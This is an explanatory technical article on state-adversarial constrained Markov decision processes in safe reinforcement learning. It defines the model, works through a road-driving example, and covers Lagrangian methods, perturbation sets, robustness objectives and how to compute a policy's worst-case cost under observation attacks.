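# State-adversarial constrained Markov decision processes

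## Decision processes with a cost budget and imperfect observations

A state-adversarial constrained Markov decision process (SA-CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. An agent collects rewards, must keep its expected cost within a fixed budget, and acts on observations that an adversary can falsify within limits. The adversary changes only these observations, not the true state, how it evolves or the costs of the agent's actions. The model belongs to safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that trains agents under safety limits. Researchers use it to study whether a controller that stays within its budget with perfect sensors still does so under the most damaging sensor errors.

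Without the adversary, the model is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which has a much older theory. The best policy in such a process may have to randomise, and it usually uses its whole cost budget. Both facts matter for the models that extend it.

### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), a reward function r and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). The starting state is drawn from an initial distribution μ0. At each step the agent sees the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The state then moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), which depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

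A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy π looks only at the current observation, which in an ordinary MDP is the state itself, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks a in s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The value function V_r(π, s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards, and it satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

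V_r(π, s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ V_r(π, s′) )

Averaging over the starting states gives a single number, V_r(π).

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a non-negative cost function c and a budget κ. The cost value V_c(π) comes from the same recursion with c in place of r, and the problem is

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. The notation follows *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). Some papers reverse the inequality. For example, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires several "constraint rewards" to stay above thresholds, which is the same problem with the sign changed. In both forms the constraint applies to an expectation, so the cost of a single run can exceed κ.

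### The road example

A vehicle drives on a road that at every step is narrow (N) or wide (W), each with probability 1/2, whatever the driver does. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and driving slowly earns 0. Only driving fast on N has a cost, which is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the step weights sum to 10. The cost budget is κ = 1.

Write p_N and p_W for the probabilities of driving fast on each kind of road. Each kind takes up half of the total weight of 10, so

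V_r = 5 p_N + 5 p_W and V_c = 5 p_N.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Fast on W only | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Fast on N only | 5 | 5 | no |
| Always fast | 10 | 5 | no |
| Fast on W, fast on N with probability 0.2 | 6 | 1 | yes |

The last row shows the optimal policy. Driving fast on W incurs no cost, so p_W = 1, and the budget allows p_N up to 0.2. The Bellman equation gives an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 from N and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from W, which average to 1. The optimal policy's expected cost is therefore slightly above κ when it starts on N. The constraint allows this because it applies to the average over μ0.

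### Why the optimum may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the road example, the best deterministic stationary policy within budget earns a reward of only 5 and incurs no cost, because the next increase in speed would add a cost of 5 and exceed the budget.

The general reason is easiest to see from a policy's occupation vector, which lists the expected discounted number of times each state-action pair occurs. Reward and cost are both linear in this vector. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) explains that in finite discounted problems the attainable vectors form a convex polytope. Its corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies, and randomised stationary policies reach every point of it. Without a constraint, a linear objective has a maximum at a corner. A budget cuts the polytope with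 a plane, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between the original corners.

The same description turns a CMDP into a linear program. In the road example, let x be the discounted count of fast steps on N and y the discounted count on W. The program maximises x + y subject to x ≤ 5, y ≤ 5 and the budget constraint x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, y = 5. Dividing x by the 5 units of weight on N recovers p_N = 0.2.

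Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints, if any feasible policy exists, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. With a single budget, such a policy randomises between two actions in at most one state, which here is N.

Randomising is unnecessary if the policy can depend on the time step. Going fast on N at time t adds 0.9^t/2 to the expected cost. A driver who goes fast on N only at steps 0, 1, 22 and a sparse set of later steps can make these costs sum to exactly 1, and earns 6. Among stationary policies on this road, only a randomised one can earn 6.

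### What a Lagrange multiplier does

Solvers for large CMDPs rarely write out the linear program. They put a price λ ≥ 0 on cost and maximise

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ ( V_c(π) − κ ).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The best value for that λ, D(λ), is an upper bound on the reward any feasible policy can earn, because a feasible policy stays within the cost budget, so the penalty subtracted from its reward is zero or negative. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound.

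In the road example, L = 5 p_W + 5(1 − λ) p_N + λ. If λ is below 1, driving fast on N increases L, and D(λ) = 10 − 4λ. If λ is above 1, driving fast on N decreases L, and D(λ) = 5 + λ. The minimum is D(1) = 6, which equals the optimal reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that these two values are always equal for discounted CMDPs with bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the convexity of the set of occupation measures, which makes the best attainable reward a concave function of the budget. In the road example, that function is 5 + κ for budgets κ up to 5 and 10 for larger budgets. Its slope at κ = 1 is the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, so one more unit of budget adds one unit of reward.

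However, knowing the optimal multiplier is not enough to find the optimal policy. At λ = 1 the term in p_N vanishes, so every p_N from 0 to 1 maximises L, including policies whose cost is five times the budget. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a monitoring task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. With the optimal multipliers, every policy maximises the Lagrangian. They expect such cases to be widespread. This happens because maximising the Lagrangian with fixed multipliers is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic solution, so wherever the constrained optimum has to randomise, the Lagrangian must have several maximisers.

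This affects primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The usual update, which *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses, raises λ when the current policy exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, in proportion to the gap. Suppose the solver finds the best policy exactly each time. When λ is just below 1, the solver returns "always fast", which has a cost of 5, and λ rises by 4 times the step size. When λ is just above 1, it returns "fast on W only", which has a cost of 0, and λ falls by the step size. The process never settles on one policy. It returns "always fast" about one time in five, so only the average over iterations has the correct cost of 1.

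Lu and colleagues describe this oscillation and object to the usual remedy of storing all the policies and drawing one at random. The guarantee then holds only in expectation over the draw. One draw in five would select a driving policy whose expected cost is 5.

Their own remedy includes a small bonus for randomness (entropy), which leaves a single best policy for each λ. With a bonus weight of 0.1 on the road, the multiplier settles near 1.14 and the policy drives fast on N with the correct probability, 0.2. It drives fast on W with probability 0.99995, which loses about 0.0002 in reward. In the approach of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent keeps updating λ while it acts, and the switching between policies meets the constraints on average over time.

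### When the budget binds

The optimal policy in the road example has a cost of exactly κ, which follows from a lemma by Liu and colleagues. They call a policy tempting if its reward is higher than that of the constrained problem's optimal policy. A tempting policy must exceed the budget, since otherwise it would be a better feasible policy than the optimal one. The lemma states that if a tempting policy exists and the policy space allows mixing, the optimal policy π* satisfies V_c(π*) = κ.

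The proof is by contradiction. Suppose V_c(π*) < κ and let π′ be tempting, so that V_c(π′) > κ. Set

α = ( κ − V_c(π*) ) / ( V_c(π′) − V_c(π*) ),

which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Toss a coin once at the start, follow π′ throughout with probability α and π* throughout otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is α V_c(π′) + (1 − α) V_c(π*) = κ, so it is feasible. Its expected reward is α V_r(π′) + (1 − α) V_r(π*), which exceeds V_r(π*). So π* was not optimal.

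If "fast on W only" is the supposed optimum in the road example and "always fast" is the temptation, then α = (1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.2, and the mixture has a reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 and a cost of 1.

The lemma needs its condition on the policy space. If the driver may use only deterministic stationary policies, "fast on W only" is the best feasible choice, and it leaves budget unspent even though "always fast" is tempting. Liu and colleagues prove the lemma by enlarging the policy space with an indicator that records the initial coin toss. This is unnecessary in a finite discounted CMDP because, by a result that Denardo and colleagues set out, every mixture has the same occupation vector as some randomised stationary policy. In the driving example, that policy tosses a coin at every narrow stretch instead of once for the whole drive, and its expected reward and cost equal those of the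 mixture.

Liu and colleagues also remark that the ordinary policy space suffices in most environments, because the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set. But the lemma's mixing argument needs convexity, which is a stronger condition. Connectedness guarantees a policy with cost κ, but not one with higher reward than every lower-cost policy. The lemma is therefore an approximation for a neural network of fixed size, and its accuracy depends on how flexible the network is. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the normalised occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε at the road's discount factor.

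If a policy's expected cost already equals its budget, any falsified observation that raises that cost, even slightly, violates the constraint.

### Where the model came from

Researchers studied adversarial observations before they added a cost budget. By 2017 several groups had shown that small changes to the input of a neural-network policy could ruin its play in video games. Early defences helped little. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, one of them raised the score under attack from −21 to −5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised the problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), an MDP plus a set of permitted false observations for each state. Their motivating example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates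 are slightly off. They argued that existing models did not fit this case. In a robust MDP the agent sees the true state and the transition probabilities vary, while a partially observable MDP has fixed observation probabilities, which cannot express a worst case. They also trained agents to act similarly on neighbouring observations, and these agents held up better under attack. According to a follow-up by four members of the group, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the first paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP.

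Liu and colleagues added the cost function and the budget in 2022. They called the subject "observational robust safe RL"; the name SA-CMDP combines Zhang and colleagues' term with the standard one for constrained processes. In this setting, an adversary that lowers the reward may not make the agent less safe, since an agent that performs badly can also stay away from hazards. An adversary that raises the reward can push the agent into high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget. In one simulated driving task, a conventionally trained policy had an average cost of 0.16 without interference and about 184 under the strongest attacks, while its reward went up. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constrained process and bounded perturbations, but also limits how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next.

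## Writing down the adversary, the objective and the budget

An SA-CMDP adds one component to a constrained process: the perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations the adversary may show when the true state is s. Zhang and colleagues write the SA-MDP as six elements, (S, A, B, r, p, γ). With the cost function, initial distribution and budget that Liu and colleagues use, the full model is

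(S, A, B, p, r, c, γ, μ0, κ).

One time step runs in this order:

1. The process is in the true state s_t.
2. The adversary, who knows s_t, picks an observation ν(s_t) from B(s_t).
3. The agent sees only ν(s_t) and takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s_t)).
4. The action earns a reward and incurs a cost, both of which depend on s_t and not on the observation.
5. The process moves on from the true state, to s′ with probability p(s′|s_t, a).

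If reward and cost also depend on the next state, steps 4 and 5 happen together.

The attacked policy π∘ν takes action a in state s with probability π(a|ν(s)). For fixed π and ν, π∘ν is an ordinary policy in the CMDP without an adversary, so V_r(π∘ν) and V_c(π∘ν) are its reward and cost values in that CMDP. The worst-case cost of π is the maximum of V_c(π∘ν) over all allowed ν, and π is robustly feasible if that maximum is at most κ.

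The adversary can only make the agent behave in s as it would in some state in B(s). A policy that acts the same way in every state, such as "always slow", is therefore immune. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes observation attacks from attacks on the state, the action and the reward. In the driving example, a state attack would narrow the road itself and an action attack would press the accelerator. An observation attack affects the cost only through the driver's choice of speed.

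### Choosing the perturbation set

Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem could become trivial if the adversary could show the agent anything. They suggest limiting the adversary to a task-specific set of neighbouring states, such as all readings within a sensor's error bounds.

The usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all points within distance ε of s. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks typically use the maximum norm, which lets every coordinate be wrong by up to ε. This suits separate sensors with known tolerances, if the coordinates are scaled so that one ε makes sense for all of them. Liu and colleagues used ε = 0.05 for a simulated car and 0.025 for a drone and a four-legged robot.

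When the agent observes through a camera, the ball is centred on the image rather than the state. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) uses this version, with observations that have far more dimensions than the state. Here ε limits the change in the image, not the error in, say, the car's position. McMahan and colleagues also let the permitted observations depend on both the true state and the original observation, which would cover a spoofing device that works only near one junction.

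A finite list of neighbours is better for categories such as "narrow" and "wide", where distance means little. It is worth checking that the list includes s itself, because Zhang and colleagues' definition does not require it. Without s, the adversary has to report a false state at every step, so a guarantee against all allowed attacks would not cover the attack-free case.

Norm balls are also symmetric, so if the adversary can show W when the truth is N, it can show N when the truth is W. Real sensor attacks may work in only one direction. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes attacks that make laser scanners detect false obstacles and attacks that hide real ones. In one hiding attack, a spoofer sends signals that reach the scanner before the obstacle's reflection, and the scanner discards the reflection. *SoK* (2025),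 a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces such an attack from the missed object through a planning error to a collision.

The road example has three versions, which later sections will use:

| Version | B(N) | B(W) | If the driver sees N, the road is | If the driver sees W, the road is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total confusion | {N, W} | {N, W} | N or W | N or W |
| False alarms only | {N} | {N, W} | N or W | W |
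| Missed alarms only | {N, W} | {W} | N | N or W |

No norm ball produces the last two versions. If N has coordinate 0 and W has coordinate 1, a ball with ε below 1 never lets the adversary confuse the two, and a larger ball lets it present either one as the other.

For a driver who speeds up on seeing W, false alarms cause needless slowing and missed alarms cause speeding on a narrow road. A one-sided set, which allows only one of these errors, therefore needs a reason for excluding the other. The vehicle in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control* has no advance information about whether an attack will add false obstacles or hide real ones, so a one-sided set would be wrong for it.

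### What the adversary knows and remembers

Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. They argue that many published attacks fit this description because the attacks compute the false observation from the current state and a network whose parameters are frozen at test time. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, ν may instead be random, with a probability distribution over B(s). Randomness does not help the adversary against a fixed policy. The intuition, given in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is that some sequence of the adversary's random choices does the most damage, and the adversary can always follow that sequence.

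Memory does not help the adversary either, provided that the agent's policy is stationary and the permitted observations depend only on the current step. McMahan and colleagues' optimal attacker needs no memory of earlier time steps. However, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent can earn more by detecting patterns in past observations than any memoryless policy can. If the agent has memory, the adversary has to consider how each false observation will affect the agent's later decisions.

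Taking the maximum over ν assumes a very well-informed attacker. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations* states this assumption explicitly, giving the attacker the policy, all deployed defences, a clean copy of the environment and the true state in real time. The attacker still does not know which action a randomised policy will draw, because it chooses the observation first. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers a black-box attacker, which cannot see inside the policy and trains a substitute to imitate it. This attacker can choose from the same permitted observations but has less information about which to use, so a bound on the worst-case cost also holds for black-box attacks. However, a policy that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a better-informed attacker.

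Some limits on the adversary span several steps. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the norm of the whole sequence of perturbations. In the driving example, a simple limit of this kind lets the adversary hide one narrow stretch per drive. Suppose the driver uses the attack-free optimum, which is to drive fast on W and to drive fast on N with probability 0.2. The adversary should hide the first narrow stretch, because discounting reduces the damage from a later attack. That stretch comes at step t with probability 1/2^(t+1), so its average discount factor is 0.5/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91. Hiding it raises the probability of driving fast there from 0.2 to 1, and the expected cost from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.91 ≈ 1.73. An adversary who can hide every narrow stretch raises the expected cost to 5.

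Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit how fast the perturbation can change. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, they require

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

Their reason is realism, since wind that blows hard from one side rarely reverses a moment later, and a policy that guards against such reversals may be too cautious. They set ε̄ to ε/5 in most of their experiments. Two perturbations of size ε differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε.

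Liang and colleagues also suggest that the extra condition can make attacks stronger. The condition removes options, so it cannot make the strongest possible attack any stronger. It can strengthen only the attacks that a search finds, because a smaller space may be easier to search.

In the version used by Xu and colleagues, the limit on change grows by α‖p_t‖ after each step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the limit starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the adversary always uses perturbations of size ε, the limit reaches 2ε after 18 steps. From then on, the limit no longer restricts the adversary. In all these cases, the adversary must remember its remaining budget, its last perturbation or the current limit.

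### Which attack the reward is measured under

Liu and colleagues state their training problem as

maximise V_r(π∘ν) subject to V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ, for all ν.

The phrase "for all ν" specifies which ν the constraint covers, but not which ν applies to the reward. Xu and colleagues also leave this open. They maximise the expected reward on attacked trajectories and require the cost limit to hold for every attacker. There are three natural ways to resolve this, each with a precedent in work on robust CMDPs, where the adversary picks the transition probabilities instead of the observations.

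| Objective | Reward to maximise | Cost to keep within κ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | minimum of V_r(π∘ν) over ν | maximum of V_c(π∘ν) over ν |
| Attack-free reward | V_r(π) | maximum of V_c(π∘ν) over ν |
| Single attack | V_r(π∘ν) for one chosen ν | V_c(π∘ν) for the same ν |

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) defines counterparts of the first two. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) uses worst-case reward, which suits tasks where failure is itself harmful, such as delivering medicine. Attack-free reward suits a system that is rarely attacked and only has to stay safe when it is. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend their version of attack-free reward for domains where disturbances affect the constraint much more than the return.

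The same policies are feasible under both objectives, but the objectives can rank them differently. On the road with false alarms only, the earlier driver who goes fast on seeing W and with probability 0.2 on seeing N has an attack-free reward of 6. The adversary cannot hide narrow road, so this driver's worst-case cost is 1. If the adversary shows every wide stretch as N, the reward falls to 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. A second driver goes fast with probability 0.2 whatever the observation, and has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 with or without an attack. The two drivers tie on worst-case reward, although the first gets three times as much reward without an attack. A designer who maximizes worst-case reward may want to break ties by attack-free reward.

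The lowest reward and the highest cost can also come from different attacks. If the adversary can only cause missed alarms, it minimises the first driver's reward by telling the truth, which gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. It maximises the cost by hiding every narrow stretch, which gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. The worst-case figures are therefore a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, but no single attack produces both.

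The single-attack objective is close to what training algorithms do. Liu and colleagues collect trajectories under one attack at a time and compute both reward and cost from them. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) likewise uses one worst-case model for both, and describes three ways to choose it: by lowest reward, highest cost, or lowest Lagrangian value.

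For the first driver on the road with missed alarms, the cost depends on the adversary's objective. Under the reward-minimising attack the cost is 1, so the policy appears feasible even though its worst-case cost is 5. Under the Lagrangian attack, the result depends on λ. Driving fast on N contributes 1 − λ per unit of weight, so the adversary reports the state truthfully if λ is below 1 and hides the narrow stretches if λ is above 1. Only the cost-maximising attack always tests the constraint properly. Liu and colleagues note that a policy within budget under this attack is within budget under every allowed attack. But the attack must maximise cost against the finished policy, not an earlier version.

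Even then, the reward figure can mislead. In Liu and colleagues' car-running task, a policy trained against the cost-maximising attack earned about 506 without interference and 553 under that attack. An objective that counts the second figure rewards the policy for going faster when deceived. On the road with false alarms, the reward under the cost-maximising attack is not well defined. Driving fast on W incurs no cost, so what the adversary shows there doesn't affect the total cost, and the first driver's reward can be anything from 2 to 6 depending on what it shows.

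### What the budget limits

The budget κ limits only the expected cost, so a robustly feasible policy stays within budget on average under any attack, but a single run can exceed it. Without an attack, the first driver's cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.69, and one very unlucky drive could cost almost 10. Since costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that a single run costs at least mκ with probability at most 1/m, which is a weak guarantee.

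Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint. Four of them, each imposed for every allowed ν, show the range:

| Limit | Guarantee under every allowed attack |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average over runs is within budget |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | At most a fraction δ of runs become unsafe |
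| Total cost with probability 1 | Every run is within budget |
| Cost of each step with probability 1 | No single step exceeds its limit |

An expected-cost budget can limit the probability of an accident. Suppose each step in an unsafe state costs 1, without discounting, over a fixed number of steps. The expected cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability of having any. A budget of 0.01 therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent. A policy can meet the 1% limit but exceed the budget. For example, a policy that is in unsafe states for 100 steps in 1% of runs, and never in the other runs, has an expected cost of 1.

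Discounting weakens the guarantee because later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.01 ensures only that the probability of an accident by step 20 is at most 0.01/0.9^20, or about 8%.

Some systems have several budgets, such as one for collisions and one for energy. Robust feasibility then requires each cost's worst-case value to be within its own budget. A designer can check the costs separately, using a different attack for each, because all costs must stay within budget under every attack.

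The strictest kind of budget, used in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023), requires the accumulated cost to stay within budget at every moment of every run, with probability 1. For example, a car must not run out of fuel on any trip, even if its average fuel use is within budget. Policies that are optimal for an expected-cost budget can exceed this limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and a good policy generally has to track the cost so far. The problem is also harder to solve, since finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two or more constraints, finding any feasible policy is also NP-hard.

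Without an adversary, the stricter limit reduces the reward only slightly. A driver who goes fast on W but speeds on only the first narrow stretch never exceeds a cost of 1 and earns about 5 + 0.91 = 5.91, compared with 6 under the expected-cost budget. With missed alarms, however, this driver cannot recognise narrow stretches and may speed on all of them. A separate, trustworthy cost meter would help, but a driver who incurred a cost of 1 at the first step would then have to go slowly for ever, because any stretch that looks wide might be narrow.

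A limit on each step restricts the driver even more. If no step may have any cost, the driver can go fast only after seeing something that rules out a narrow road. Seeing W rules it out if there are only false alarms, but no observation does if there are missed alarms or total confusion, so the driver then has to go slowly everywhere. Wachi and colleagues observe more generally that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 usually gives more safety and less reward.

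### Checking a paper's robustness claim

- Find out what the adversary controls. In online learning, an "adversarial" CMDP can mean something quite different: in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), the adversary chooses the constraints over time.
- Compare the perturbation set with the sensor faults expected in use, including their direction and units, and see whether ε was the same in training and testing.
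- Look for any memory or links between time steps, on either side. A guarantee against linked perturbations does not cover perturbations that can jump.
- Write out the objective with a named attack for the reward and another for the cost. If the paper does not specify them, the training algorithm usually shows which were used.
- Separate a proven bound from a list of attacks that failed. In Liu and colleagues' car-running task, a policy trained on random noise had an average cost of only 0.28 under one attack, but did hardly better than a conventionally trained policy under the cost-maximising one.
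- Check whether the reported cost is the constrained quantity. Experiments often report undiscounted totals per episode, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) warns that an attack which ends an episode early can lower the total while doing more damage. Ten violations in 100 steps is a lower total than 20 in 1,000, but five times the rate.
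- Look at the spread as well as the mean. Xu and colleagues report an average cost of 3.84 for their method under attack, with a standard deviation of 6.45.

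## Computing the worst-case cost of a given policy

Checking whether a policy is robustly feasible requires knowing its worst-case cost. Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has decisions to make, so finding this cost means solving an ordinary MDP. This avoids trying every attack, which is impossible in practice even for small problems. With 100 states and five permitted observations in each, there are 5^100 deterministic stationary attacks.

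### The adversary's decision process

The states of the adversary's MDP are the true states, and its actions in state s are the observations in B(s). Suppose the adversary shows o when the true state is s. The agent draws an action from π(·|o), and the process moves on from s. Averaging over the agent's action gives the transition probabilities and the expected cost of the step:

p̂(s′|s,o) = Σ_a π(a|o) p(s′|s,a)

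ĉ(s,o) = Σ_a π(a|o) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) c(s,a,s′)

The adversary maximises the expected discounted sum of ĉ. Zhang and colleagues introduced this construction for an adversary that minimises reward, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to cost. Both papers let the adversary show the policy any state but impose a large penalty for states outside B(s), which has the same effect as excluding them.

The corresponding Bellman operator T turns a function V on the states into another one:

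(TV)(s) = max over o in B(s) of [ ĉ(s,o) + γ Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,o) V(s′) ]

T is a contraction: it shrinks the largest difference between any two functions U and V by at least the factor γ. To see this, take a state s and suppose (TU)(s) is the larger of the two values. Let o be the observation that attains the maximum for U. Since o is also available for V, and ĉ(s,o) cancels,

(TU)(s) − (TV)(s) ≤ γ Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,o) ( U(s′) − V(s′) ) ≤ γ max |U − V|.

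T therefore has exactly one fixed point V*, and repeated application converges to it from any starting function.

V*(s) is the worst-case expected cost from state s. Whatever observation the adversary shows, even if it chooses randomly or based on past steps, the expected cost of the current step plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s). Applying this inequality n times shows that the expected discounted cost of the first n steps, plus a remaining term, is at most V*(s). The remaining term is non-negative because costs are, so it can be dropped. The bound holds for every n, so no attack can make the total expected cost exceed V*(s). An adversary that always shows an observation attaining the maximum reaches this bound. This attack is deterministic and stationary, and the same attack is worst from every starting state. The worst-case cost of π is therefore the average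 of V* over the initial state distribution μ0.

### Solving it

For finite problems, value iteration works as follows:

1. Compute ĉ(s,o) and p̂(s′|s,o) for every state s and every o in B(s).
2. Set V_0 = 0 in every state.
3. Compute V_{k+1} = TV_k, and repeat.
4. Stop when γ^k c_max/(1 − γ) is small enough, where c_max is the largest possible cost of a step.
5. In each state, record the observation that attains the maximum. These observations form the attack.

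V_k is the worst-case cost of the first k steps, so it approaches V* from below, and V* is at most V_k + γ^k c_max/(1 − γ). A designer checking only whether the policy is robustly feasible can often stop iterating early. The policy is robustly feasible if the average of this upper bound over μ0 is at most κ, and it is not robustly feasible if the average of V_k over μ0 exceeds κ.

A linear program computes the worst-case cost of a stationary policy exactly. It minimises the average of V over μ0, subject to V(s) ≥ ĉ(s,o) + γ Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,o) V(s′) for every s and every o in B(s). It has one variable per state and one constraint per permitted pair of state and observation, so solving it takes polynomial time in a finite problem.

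McMahan and colleagues prove the same for adversaries that can also change the state, the action or the reward. They split each time step into four sub-steps with discount factor γ^(1/4). The formula for p̂ multiplies the policy by the transition probabilities, so it is quadratic when both are linear in features. With sub-steps, each transition involves either the policy or the transition probabilities, but not both, so it stays linear. Standard methods for linear MDPs can then find an optimal attack when there are too many states to list. An attacker who does not know the policy or the environment can also learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

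Their test problem is a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the attacker can falsify the agent's position only in two unguarded regions. The optimal policy earns 3 without an attack, but under the best observation attack it walks into lava repeatedly and earns −100. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses a similar grid, where the policy is a table rather than a neural network. An adversary that could report only a neighbouring cell still drove the agent into a trap repeatedly. Smoother or larger networks would not remove this kind of weakness, because it lies in the policy itself.

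### Attacks on the road example

In the version of the road example with total confusion, the adversary can show the driver N or W regardless of the true state. The driver follows the policy that is optimal without attacks. He always drives fast after seeing W and does so with probability 0.2 after seeing N.

When the road is narrow, showing W gives an expected cost of 1 for the step and showing N gives 0.2. The next stretch of road does not depend on the driver's action, so the adversary shows W. When the road is wide, neither observation leads to a cost. If m is the average of V*(N) and V*(W), then

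V*(N) = 1 + 0.9m, V*(W) = 0.9m, and so m = 0.5 + 0.9m = 5.

The worst-case cost is 5, the average of 5.5 from a narrow start and 4.5 from a wide one. After k rounds, value iteration gives an average of 5(1 − 0.9^k), so the first three values are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355. The third exceeds the budget of 1, which proves that the policy is not robustly feasible. Guaranteeing the worst-case cost to within 0.01 takes 66 rounds.

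There are only four deterministic stationary attacks, counting the truthful one:

| Shown on N | Shown on W | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | W | 6 | 1 |
| W | W | 10 | 5 |
| W | N | 6 | 5 |
| N | N | 2 | 1 |

A cost-maximising attack shows W when the road is narrow, and what it shows when the road is wide does not matter. The reward-maximising attack always shows W. The reward-minimising attack, the usual one in ordinary reinforcement learning, always shows N and misses the violation, as it did with missed alarms. It also left costs within the limit in Liu and colleagues' robot simulations.

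Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. They chose the second criterion because an operator can usually monitor progress on the task, such as speed, while a safety violation may only become visible in a crash. Both attacks that show W on narrow road are effective and stealthy. An operator who also looked for unusually high rewards would notice the attack that always shows W, but not the one that swaps the two readings, because swapping leaves the expected reward at exactly 6.

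### When a higher reward implies a broken budget

Liu and colleagues prove that if π* is optimal for the constrained problem and an attack ν raises its reward, the attack must also push its cost over the budget. This is because the attacked policy π*∘ν is "tempting", meaning it earns more reward than π*, and every tempting policy exceeds the budget.

The Lagrange multiplier shows how large the violation must be. Let λ* > 0 be an optimal multiplier for the attack-free problem. When the optimal reward equals its dual bound, as it does under Slater's condition, every policy π′ satisfies V_r(π′) − λ*(V_c(π′) − κ) ≤ V_r(π*). Rearranging this for the attacked policy gives

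V_c(π*∘ν) ≥ κ + ( V_r(π*∘ν) − V_r(π*) ) / λ*.

On the road, λ* = 1, so an attack that raises the reward from 6 to 10 must raise the cost to at least 1 + 4 = 5. The attack raises it to exactly 5.

The result requires a perturbation set large enough for some attack to raise the reward. If the adversary can only raise false alarms, no attack increases either the reward or the cost, but in other problems an attack can increase the cost alone. Suppose the only false observation allowed on narrow road makes the driver swerve, which earns nothing and costs 1. A reward-maximising adversary would report the true state, while a cost-maximising one would make the driver swerve on every narrow stretch, for a total cost of 5.

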